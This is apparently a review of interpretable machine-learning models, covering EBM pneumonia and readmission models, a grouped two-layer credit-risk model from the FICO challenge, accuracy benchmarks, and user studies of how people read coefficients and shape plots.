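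Correlated features can also produce false pairs. If x₃ closely follows x₂, an interaction between x₁ and x₂ looks much like one between x₁ and x₃. When Lou and colleagues set up such a case, FAST selected a false pair, but its weight shrank quickly as fitting continued with both the true and false pairs in the model. This correction may not always be enough. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) describes spurious interactions with redundant features as a continuing problem in EBMs.

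### Reading and editing the terms

The age curve is about −0.25 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The temperature curve adds at least one point for temperatures above 41.5°C. Each point multiplies the odds of death by e, or about 2.7. An average risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to a score of −2.2.

An 86-year-old and a 40-year-old whose other terms are all zero have scores of −1.85 and −2.45, which correspond to risks of 14 and 8 per cent. A fever that adds one point to each score raises these risks to 30 and 19 per cent, an increase of 16 percentage points for the older patient and 11 for the younger. The curves therefore can't be read as changes in probability.

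The heat map for age and cancer shows the highest risk for the youngest adults with cancer, and lower risk for patients who developed it later in life. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, as expected. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the youngest cancer patients had childhood cancers that doctors had not been able to cure.

Several other plots revealed something about how hospitals treated patients or recorded data:

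| Term | What the plot shows | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lower risk | Intensive care |
| Chronic lung disease; history of chest pain | Lower risk | Possibly earlier or more aggressive care |
| Blood urea nitrogen recorded as 0 | Lower risk | Doctors did not order the test for patients who seemed healthy |
| Heart rate from 40 to 120 | Almost no change in risk | No patient has a recorded value in this range, apparently because staff entered normal rates as 0 |
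| Age | Small jumps at 67 and 86 | Retirement, changes in treatment or an artefact of fitting |

The 1990s researchers missed the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain, even though they used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight that anyone can look up. A readable term helps only if someone examines it and knows enough medicine to suspect a problem.

An expert can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Setting it to zero makes the model ignore asthma, which is still wrong if asthmatic patients are in more danger without intensive care. To redraw it, the expert has to take a number from medical knowledge or another study, because few asthmatic patients in the data went without that care.

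The same problem limits what the other curves can show. The asthma curve described the patients in the data correctly, but it did not show what asthma does to a patient with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that readable models make causal interpretations tempting, even though the models are based on correlations.

### What a fully mixed network could have hidden

In the additive model, asthma can affect the score only through its own term and any pair term that includes it. An inspector can find these terms by name. In a network that mixes all the features together, no single part contains the effect of asthma, and the effect can differ between patients.

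An inspector could probably have found the asthma pattern in the network by switching asthma on and off in every patient's record and averaging the change in the output, because the pattern was common among asthmatic patients. Repeating the check for all 46 features would not have taken much work. But the average could miss a pattern limited to a small group, such as asthmatic patients over 70 with normal blood pressure, and there are an enormous number of such groups. An additive model of order two cannot contain a separate three-way effect on the log-odds, so its 56 plots show everything it does.

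Testing the network's accuracy would not have exposed the problem either. The patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so treating asthma as protective would have improved the model's score.

The network would also have been harder to repair. Changing one term of the additive model leaves the others as they were, but retraining a network to respond differently to asthma can change how it responds to other features, so the inspector would have to check it again.

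The history supports readable models in general more than it supports curves. A rule learner first exposed the asthma pattern, and logistic regression also contained it, as a single negative weight that the researchers could have reversed. The 2015 model could also be read and corrected, but it was more accurate and captured nonlinear effects, such as the rise in risk at both low and high body temperatures.

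### From 56 terms to 4,456

Caruana and colleagues also built a larger model of the same type to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each. It has 4,456 terms, about 80 times as many as the pneumonia model, but the same interaction order, so comparing the two shows the effect of size when the form of routing stays the same.

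Caruana and colleagues examined the model's predictions for three patients rather than going through the whole model. For each patient, they sorted the terms by how much each one added to the risk. For one patient, who had a 93 per cent predicted probability of readmission, the largest contributions came from counts of previous hospital visits, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. The researchers report that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a single patient.

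Explaining one prediction therefore remained manageable, but auditing the whole model became much harder. The team found the problem with chest pain by reading the pneumonia model's plots. In the readmission model, a similar error could go unnoticed if the affected term never ranked near the top for the patients someone examined. A large model can be hard to audit even when every term is simple. Caruana and colleagues did not measure how well anyone understood either model, so the comparison rests on how they chose to examine them.

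The choice of pairs also becomes less certain. The readmission data have about 7.8 million possible pairs of features, roughly 40 for every patient in the training set, and the model includes 500 pairs. Lou and colleagues found that FAST performed poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs, so some of the 500 heat maps may show interactions that do not exist.

### Credit can move between curves

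The patient with the 93 per cent risk had visited the hospital 40 times, including 19 inpatient stays in the past 12 months, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. Each count has its own curve, and the four contributions were 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21. But the counts overlap, since every stay in the past three months also appears in the other three totals. The combined contribution of about 1.1 is more trustworthy than its division among the four curves, because the model could have divided it differently and predicted almost as well.

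Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when a combination of functions of other features can closely reproduce one feature's curve. Checking for ordinary correlation can miss it. Suppose one feature is the difference between a patient's temperature and normal, with values −1, 0 and 1 equally common, and another is the size of that difference, which is 1, 0 and 1 respectively. Their correlation is zero. Yet adding any multiple of the size to the first curve and subtracting the same multiple from the second changes no predictions, so the first curve could be flat, U-shaped or an upside-down U.

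The fitting method determines how such features share the credit. Suppose two features are exact copies, and each fitting step removes a fraction η of the remaining residual. If the steps alternate between them, the first feature gets

η + η(1 − η)² + η(1 − η)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − η)

of the total effect. With η = 0.01, the first gets 50.25 per cent and the second 49.75 per cent. With η = 1, the first gets everything. This is why EBMs take turns among the features and use a very low learning rate, which Nori and colleagues say makes the order of the features irrelevant. Equal sharing has a disadvantage, however. If five features measure nearly the same thing, a strong effect can appear as five weak ones, and none may rank near the top of a sorted list.

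This makes editing less reliable. If the protective effect of intensive care is spread over asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease, setting the asthma term to zero removes only part of it. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining can be worse, because the model can shift some of asthma's effect onto the remaining features. Without retraining, the other terms stay the same, so the editor at least knows exactly what has changed.

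The same function can also be split in different ways between a pair term and the curves of its two features. On inputs of 0 and 1, exclusive-or equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which gives each feature a rising curve and a pair term that offsets the rise when both are 1. It can also be written with two flat curves and everything in the pair term. Shifting every term to an average of zero does not determine which version to use, because both can meet that condition.

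Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) address this in *GAMI-Net*, which uses a small neural network for each term. During training, they penalise any overlap between a pair term and the curves of its features, measured by the average product of the pair term and each curve. If the four input combinations are equally common, this average is −0.25 for each feature in the version of exclusive-or with rising curves and zero in the version with flat curves, so the penalty favours the flat curves. The penalty makes the division more consistent, but it is still a convention about where to put the effect.

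### Equally accurate models with different curves

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) fitted several kinds of additive model, each with one curve per feature, to ten datasets. The four best methods had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but some of their curves led to different conclusions.

One dataset was used to predict which of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. A standard EBM, which takes the features in turn, showed a clear effect of race. A variant that always chose the most useful feature next showed almost none, and its AUC was 74.5 per cent, against 74.3 for the standard EBM. Chang and colleagues suggest that such a model can shift racial bias into other features that are correlated with race. A flat curve for race is therefore not evidence that a model treats racial groups alike. The variant's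 prediction error was 0.5 per cent higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 6 per cent higher for Asian defendants, of whom there were only 31.

The smoothness of the curves also matters. In intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for a measure of blood oxygen had a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. Someone had filled in this value, the average, for patients without a measurement, who tended to be healthier. A model made of splines, which are smooth curves, could not show the drop and distorted the curve on both sides of it.

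But tree-based methods can also show jumps that are not there. The EBM's curve for blood pressure had dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors starting stronger treatment at these values. When they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, the tree-based methods still showed a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225. Some of the original dips may therefore be artefacts, and so may the jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

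Caruana and colleagues argued that the extra detail in their curves was probably real, because a spline model of the pneumonia data was less accurate. The later comparison by Chang and colleagues weakens this argument. Using the same data but different software and test patients, they measured an AUC of 85.2 per cent for splines and 85.3 per cent for the EBM, so accuracy could not show which curves were right.

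They also generated artificial outcomes for the pneumonia patients from five known additive models and measured how well each method recovered the true curves. On a scale where 0 is the worst method and 100 the best, a method that favours flat segments scored at least 64 in all five tests, while the lowest score was 40 for the EBM and 4 for splines. An inspector who wants to learn about the data, and not just the model, should fit several kinds of curve and be cautious about any detail that appears in only one. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) notes that the choice of method may also affect how easily people read the plots.

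### What additivity costs in accuracy

In 2015, additivity did not seem to make predictions worse on the pneumonia data. The model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Neither of those two models was limited to one or two features per term. But prediction methods for tabular data have improved a great deal since then.

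*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win on 91 per cent of datasets. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000. *TabAbax* (2026) includes the full ranking as of October 2026. The table below gives selected ratings, each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset, and its expected share of wins against an EBM, calculated from the ratings.

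| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-ranked method | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 71% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% | 39% |
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 18% |

All but the top method combine several tuned configurations. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to inspect, has a rating of 1,220.

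The comparison with LightGBM gives the better estimate of how much additivity reduces performance, because both methods use boosted trees trained only on the dataset at hand. LightGBM should win about seven times in ten, but its average gap to the best method is only 3.5 percentage points smaller than the EBM's. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the restriction to single features and pairs may not explain the whole difference. The EBM does worse on the 13 datasets that require predicting a quantity. Its rating there is 1,150, against 1,515 for LightGBM, which implies that LightGBM would win 89 per cent of the time, although the uncertainty is large with so few datasets.

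Kumo-Tabular's much larger lead reflects both its freedom to mix features and its extra training. It is a foundation model, a network trained on many other tables before it is used on the one at hand. The total gap still matters to a hospital choosing a model today.

The results behind the average also differ widely between datasets. In tests by Chang and colleagues, an EBM without pair terms did slightly better than a random forest on the pneumonia data, with an AUC of 85.3 per cent against 84.5. On one of the intensive-care datasets, the random forest did better, with 86.0 per cent against 83.4.

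## The credit-risk model: one score for each group of features

A loan-default model from Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University and outside collaborators works in two steps, whereas the pneumonia model adds up all its terms in one. The loan model first computes a risk score for each group of related features, such as those about late payments, and then combines the group scores.

The Duke team built the model for the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the American credit-scoring company FICO set in 2018. FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised records, each with 23 features, of applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's home. Entrants had to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, as about half did. They were supposed to build a black box and explain its predictions,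 but the Duke team submitted a model that people could read directly.

IBM Research won the challenge and New York University came second, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*. The Duke team received a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award, though some accounts wrongly call this model the winner.

According to FICO, the main prize depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and on how long they took to read. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the judges saw partial explanations for only four cases and could not use the Duke team's interactive display. FICO ranked the Duke entry first in its own evaluation, but the team never learned the criteria. The prizes are therefore weak evidence about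 how well anyone could inspect the models.

### From 23 features to ten scores

The team used FICO's descriptions of the features to sort them into ten groups of one to four features each. One group, Trade Open Time, contains the months since the applicant's oldest account opened, the months since the newest opened, and the average age of the accounts. "Trade" is the industry's word for a credit account. Another group, Delinquency, contains four features about late payments. A third contains only a risk estimate from an outside source.

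Each group k has a small model that estimates the probability of default from that group's features alone:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ))

The sum covers the features in the group, bₖ is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. Each shape function fₚ is a staircase with a few levels. The second layer gives each group a weight αₖ and combines the ten probabilities:

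r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

The simplest way to train the model is to fit each group's score to the actual defaults separately and then fit the weights. Each group score then means the risk of default when the lender knows only that group's features. Training both layers together for the final prediction could weaken that meaning. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports that optimising the group scores and the final prediction together gave almost the same results as training them separately.

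The model also has sign constraints. For a feature that should lower risk as it rises, such as the average age of accounts, the staircase adds zero or more points for falling below each threshold. For a feature that should raise risk, the inequalities are reversed. Features with no expected direction are unconstrained. The weights αₖ cannot be negative either. Since σ is an increasing function, a change in the favourable direction on a constrained feature can never raise the final risk, whatever the applicant's other features are. An auditor can verify this from the signs of the coefficients, whereas a fully mixed network would need a separate proof or extensive testing.

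The guarantee covers changes to only one feature at a time. Opening a new account changes the average age of the accounts, the time since the newest one opened and the total number of accounts, so overall it can raise or lower the predicted risk. Sign constraints also don't supply missing knowledge. In the pneumonia model, a constraint could have stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but probably only by setting the asthma term to zero.

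### Reading a decision

An applicant with an outside risk estimate of 33, where higher is better, is below all four of the model's thresholds, 64, 71, 76 and 81, which add 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 points. Everyone with a recorded estimate also gets −1.094 points, so the total is 1.799. The model converts this to a default risk of 81.9 per cent, which implies that the group's constant is about −0.29. With that constant, a reader can calculate the risk for every other level from its points.

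| Outside risk estimate | Points | Default risk from this group alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 | 82% |
| 64–70 | 1.017 | 67% |
| 71–75 | 0.269 | 49% |
| 76–80 | −0.326 | 35% |
| 81 or more | −1.094 | 20% |
| No credit-bureau record, or no investigation | 1.094 | 69% |

The applicant can see that raising the estimate from 33 to 60 would change nothing, while reaching 64 would help. An auditor might question the last row, because people with no record get a slightly higher risk than people with an estimate of 64 to 70. The sign constraints do not apply to missing values.

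Neither of them can see how the outside source produced the estimate, which combines several other markers of risk. If late payments lower the estimate, they also affect the decision through a group whose name does not include them.

The second layer shows how much each group adds to the final log-odds. In the team's demonstration, an applicant called "Demo 1" has a predicted default risk of 95.2 per cent, or 2.99 in log-odds. Delinquency (1.973) and Trade Open Time (1.947) contribute the most. Together they add 3.92, so the constant and the other eight groups must contribute a total of −0.93.

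No group can contribute a negative amount, because its weight and its probability are both at least zero. Only the constant can lower the predicted risk, and every group appears to raise it for every applicant. As a result, the ranking of groups by contribution is easy to misread. A group with a weight of 4 and a risk of 50 per cent contributes 2 points, while a group with a weight of 2 and a risk of 95 per cent contributes 1.9. The first group ranks higher even if 50 per cent is average for it and 95 per cent is exceptional for the second. The pneumonia model avoids this problem by shifting each curve to an average of zero, and the same adjustment would work here.

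To give reasons for a decision, the model takes the two largest groups and lists the two largest factors in each. For Demo 1, the list is:

- the worst delinquency in the past 12 months has a code of 6 or less
- 95 per cent or fewer of the accounts have never been delinquent
- the average account age is 48 months or less
- the average account age is 69 months or less

The last item adds no information, since anyone below 48 months is also below 69. The list accurately reports which coefficients were large, but its four items give the applicant only three facts.

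### What grouping buys and costs

Someone reading a single decision can start with the ten group scores and examine only the ones that matter. A full audit is no shorter, because it still has to cover the 23 step functions, as well as the ten weights and ten S-curves.

Grouping also limits how much similar evidence can add to the predicted risk. Suppose a group starts at a log-odds of 0 and two warning signs each add 2. The first sign raises the group's risk from 50 to 88 per cent, but the second raises it only to 98 per cent. The group can never contribute more than its weight, however many warning signs there are. In the hospital readmission model, four overlapping counts of previous visits each added to the risk without such a limit.

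The two warning signs interact by weakening each other's effect. If the group starts at −4 instead, they strengthen each other's effect. The first sign then raises the risk from 2 to 12 per cent, and the second raises it to 50 per cent. But an S-curve applied to a sum can produce only some kinds of interaction, and exclusive-or is not one of them.

This restriction makes the groups easier to read than you would expect from their interaction order. A general function of four features would need a four-dimensional plot, but four step functions and an S-curve fully describe the Delinquency group. How easily a sub-model can be inspected therefore depends on how it combines its features as well as how many it receives.

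Features in different groups cannot interact on the log-odds scale. Given the group sizes, at most 24 of the 253 possible pairs of the 23 features can fall within a group. The model cannot learn, for example, that heavy credit-card debt is a worse sign in someone with a short credit history. The effect of debt on the predicted probability can vary with credit history only through the final conversion from log-odds to probability.

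Someone with knowledge of the field also has to choose the groups, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. More than one grouping is reasonable. FICO's own credit scores use five categories, including payment history, amounts owed and length of credit history, while the Duke model uses ten.

Group names can mislead, too. The full list of features in Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* includes the number of accounts ever 60 or more days overdue and the number ever 90 or more days overdue. Neither is among the four features in Delinquency, so both must belong to other groups. An auditor who looked only at the Delinquency score would underestimate the full effect of late payments.

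A small dataset can require broader groups than a reader would like. Chen and colleagues also fitted the model to a German dataset with 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. They used only two groups, one for credit and loan information and one for personal information, because more groups tended to overfit. At least one of these groups must contain ten or more features, and an applicant learns very little from a high score for "personal information".

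A model can learn some of these choices during training. FICO's *Deep Dive* describes a neural network that limits the number of inputs to each hidden unit and learns which features to combine. InterpretCC, a more recent design, learns a gate that chooses among feature groups for each case. Learned combinations remove the need to define groups by hand, but they may not match any category a loan officer would recognise.

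### Accuracy on the challenge data

Chen and colleagues used cross-validation with ten test sets to compare the model with many others. In the table, "stepped" inputs are the yes-or-no threshold features that make up the staircases.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Stepped | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Single-layer additive model | Stepped | 73.6% | 0.805 |
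| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Stepped | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer fully connected network | Stepped | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | Original | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer fully connected network | Original | 68.4% | 0.750 |
| IBM's rule model | – | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The top four models are within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, and each one's accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. Stepped inputs made a larger difference than routing, raising the fully connected network's accuracy by 4.7 points. Comparing the additive model only with networks trained on the original features would have made it look much better than it is.

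The single-layer model has no interactions on the log-odds scale, yet it did almost as well as the two-layer model and the fully connected network. The models therefore had little to gain from interactions in these data, and preventing interactions between groups did not measurably reduce performance. The team's explanation in 2018 was that most algorithms perform about equally well when every feature is already meaningful. FICO likewise accepts that highly predictive models need not be black boxes, "at least not in credit scoring". The result would not carry over to data with strong interactions, and the comparison predates the foundation models that now lead the rankings for tabular data.

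Later work on the same data suggests that short explanations do not require this kind of model. For one high-risk applicant, the team's software produced a rule with two conditions: an outside risk estimate of at most 63, and a revolving balance of at least 73 per cent of the credit limit. The model predicted default for all 700 people in the data who met both. When Chen and colleagues generated the shortest possible rule for each of the roughly 10,000 applicants, the rules used 2.9 features on average and took less than seven seconds each to generate. About one in ten covered fewer than ten people, which makes them less convincing as general patterns.

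In *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) applied the method to several credit-risk models and again found short rules within seconds. The method uses only a model's predictions, so it works however the model routes its features. Its rules are weaker than sufficient explanations because they hold for every applicant in the dataset but not necessarily for new applicants. Other researchers have since used the same data to test explanations proven to hold for every allowed input.

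### Separating routing from size

The two-layer model routes its features narrowly, but it is also small. The outside risk estimate has eight coefficients: four for the thresholds, one for having a recorded value and three for different kinds of missing value. If all 23 features had eight coefficients each, the model would have 184 coefficients plus 21 weights and constants, or 205 parameters in total.

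Chen and colleagues point out that their fully connected network has essentially the same form as the two-layer model, except that every stepped input feeds every hidden unit. With ten hidden units and the same 184 inputs, it would have 1,861 parameters. Removing connections limits which inputs reach each hidden unit and also reduces the number of parameters, so if people found the two-layer model easier to inspect, either change could be the reason.

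A fairer comparison would use a fully connected network of the same size, such as one with the 23 original features, eight hidden units and 201 parameters. A person with a calculator could work through either model in about the same time. But in the fully connected network, each feature feeds into all eight units, and its effect can depend on the other 22 features. Researchers could ask people the same questions about both models, for example which features drove a decision or how the risk would change if one feature changed. If people answered better for the two-layer model, its size could not be the reason, although its stepped inputs might explain some of the difference.

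The reverse test would keep the ten groups but give each staircase hundreds of levels, to see whether people's answers got worse as the model grew. Another test would shuffle the features among groups of the same sizes. If people did just as well with the shuffled groups, narrow routing would be enough by itself. If they did worse, much of the benefit would come from groups that match how people already think about credit.

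Chen and colleagues ran none of these tests. They came closest on the German data, where they compared the two-group model with a fully connected network that also had two hidden units. The AUCs were 0.807 and 0.804, but they didn't measure how well people could read either model.

The challenge provides some evidence that size matters for at least one task. The judges had to predict a model's output from its explanation, which favours a model that is quick to work through, and IBM's first-prize model uses only six questions. Chen and colleagues object that ease of calculation is a poor measure of explainability, and that applicants may distrust a model that ignores most of their credit history. They were competitors, so their objection is not impartial, but the IBM model's small size does have a drawback. Its yes-or-no answers, with an AUC of 0.621, rank applicants by risk much less well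 than the additive models do.

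## An experiment on whether people understand larger additive models

To test whether size alone makes a model harder to inspect, an experiment has to change the number of features without changing how the model combines them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using models that predict apartment prices. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

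### The models and the task

Almost all the apartments were real ones that had sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances to the subway and a school. The smaller model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

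The larger model kept these three numbers and added a weighted term for each of the other six features. Both models are linear, so every shape function is a straight line and the interaction order is one. Both models explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices. Their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the apartments in the experiments.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve new ones. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual selling price.

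### Predicting and following the model

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw eight coefficients did worse than every other group, including the groups that saw none. The published test statistics imply that going from two features to eight increased the average error about four times as much when the coefficients were visible as when they were hidden. In the second experiment, with 750 new people and all the prices divided by ten, the ratio was about seven.

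Visible coefficients therefore helped only when there were few of them. A person can work out the price in their head from two features, but with eight they have to add up eight products, including a negative product for the total number of rooms.

People did not follow the model more closely when they could predict it. On the ten ordinary apartments, the price estimates of people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients differed from its predictions as much as the estimates of people with a hidden eight-feature model differed from that model's. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The group with eight visible coefficients deviated most and made the least accurate estimates, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned these comparisons.

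The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far a prediction changed someone's mind. Participants estimated each price before and after seeing the model's prediction, and the researchers calculated

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and revises their estimate to $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

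### Noticing a bad prediction

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Under the two-feature model, its price is $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom the price would be $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms nearly double it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the error to the models not accounting for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. A third bathroom is presumably worth less in a home with one bedroom than in a home with four, but the models have no interaction between the two features. The larger model includes the number of bedrooms, but it still adds the same amount for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there are.

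In the first two experiments, people who could see that each bathroom adds $350,000 stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though seeing this might be expected to help them spot the problem. In the third experiment, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference. The other unusual apartment had two bathrooms and sold for $649,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction for this apartment, but their price estimates were less accurate.

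The researchers suggested two causes. One was information overload, in which the coefficients might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction were still on the screen when they made their final estimates. People who knew the coefficients had correctly guessed a high number, while the others guessed lower because they seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed the price people had estimated before they knew about the model.

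The fourth experiment tested this explanation on 800 people. It removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step, and it used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw the coefficients, and half of each group saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The test apartments were the invented one and an even stranger one, with the same numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before, but with the warning the difference was not significant.

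This supports the idea that people had overlooked the layout, and it shows that the effect does not depend on anchoring to one's own guess. The evidence for overload is weaker, because a warning would help anyone who had missed the layout, whatever the reason. For the smaller apartment, a p-value of 0.10 also does not rule out a remaining effect. The display contained only two coefficients and a constant, so the effect can't be due to a large model, and if this was overload, very little information was enough to cause it.

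Seeing the coefficients did help the researchers. They designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much weight the models gave to bathrooms, and they say this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing how a model works may help people who are looking for its faults, even if it does not help people who use it to judge one case after another.

### More features, the same way of combining them

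Every term in both models takes a single feature, yet people were much worse at predicting the larger model's output when they could see how it worked. This is evidence that the combination of features is not the only thing that matters for predicting a model's output.

But a longer model is harder to simulate almost by definition. Participants did not have to say how much another bathroom would add to a price, which they could have looked up in either list of coefficients. The experiment also used models with at most eight features, a narrow test of size given that the pneumonia model has 56 terms.

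The two models differed in more than length. In the larger model, the negative weight on total rooms corrects for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, but participants may have thought it was a mistake. Participants given the two-feature model could see six features it didn't use, which may have made it seem too crude to trust.

The experiment cannot show how interactions affect understanding, because none of its models contained one. A further test could compare two models that both use bedrooms, bathrooms and square footage. One would add a fixed amount for every bathroom, and the other would add the same amount but count bathrooms only up to the number of bedrooms. If people were worse at predicting the second model's output, the number of features could not be the reason. The second model would also avoid the error that participants missed.

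### Data scientists reading additive models

The apartment models each fit on one line, but most additive models have curves. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how well data scientists read such models. To predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, they trained an explainable boosting machine, with one curve per feature, and a boosted-tree model that could mix features. The two were about equally accurate. Participants given the boosted trees used SHAP plots to interpret them.

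In the first study, 11 data scientists worked with one model or the other. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four participants questioned the spike. One participant, reading the additive model's plot, wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". As with the pneumonia model's plots, a visible error helped only if someone recognised it. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, counting any expression of doubt, and rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

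A survey of 197 data scientists compared the two kinds of display more directly. Those with the additive model answered more questions correctly, felt more confident and reported less mental effort than those with SHAP. This is some evidence that a model with separate curves is easier to read than one that mixes its features. But the two groups also saw different plots, which may account for some of the gap. Two of the researchers, Nori and Caruana, helped develop the additive method.

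Most participants did not understand the output of either tool. When asked what the score axis meant on the plots for single features, 1.9 per cent of participants described it accurately, and 47.6 per cent showed no understanding of it. For some participants, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This reduced people's confidence in the model but not their willingness to deploy it.

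In the survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. A smaller study by Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), *From Curiosity to Caution*, suggests that experience does not always help. The researchers gave SHAP plots to 23 data scientists, and the novices answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly, against 74 per cent for the experts. They attribute this to novices examining the plots thoroughly while experts skimmed them, but with so few people the gap could be due to chance.

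### Doctors reading curves and heatmaps

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested a model with interactions. The model used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital examined four of its curves and four of its heatmaps. Half of the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

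The doctors correctly judged 83 per cent of the yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as that one breathing rate carried a lower risk than another, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did about as well on heatmaps as on curves, so a single pair interaction did not seem much harder to read than a single feature. Their difficulties included curves that fluctuated, bins too narrow to see and heatmaps with faint colours.

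The doctors also decided whether the term shown in each plot should stay in the model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some wanted to remove any term that conflicted with their medical knowledge, while others would keep such terms and treat the predictions with caution. A hospital would therefore need a way to settle which terms to delete.

Before showing the model to doctors, Hegselmann and colleagues cut it from all 714 available features to 34 so that people could review it in a reasonable time, and its AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.850. The smaller model still had 34 curves and 34 heatmaps, and each doctor saw only eight of these 68 plots. The 83 per cent therefore measures how well the doctors read individual terms, not whether they could audit the whole model.

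### Different ways of showing interactions

None of these studies varied the interactions while keeping the features the same. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) compared additive explanations with ones that include interactions. The explanations with interactions tended to be more accurate, but after a user study with machine learning practitioners, the paper concluded that they were "not a panacea". However, it compared explanations of models rather than models with different structures.

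More recent work suggests that the display matters a great deal. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for showing interactions among several features in a black-box model. The tool's test users were all experienced in machine learning, but all struggled with the display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces heatmaps with several curves for the same feature and a rule for choosing between them. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. The rules can also create jumps. The model switches temperature curves between 6 and 7 am, so moving the hour past that point also changes the contribution of temperature.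 Dotted lines mark such jumps on the plot for the hour.

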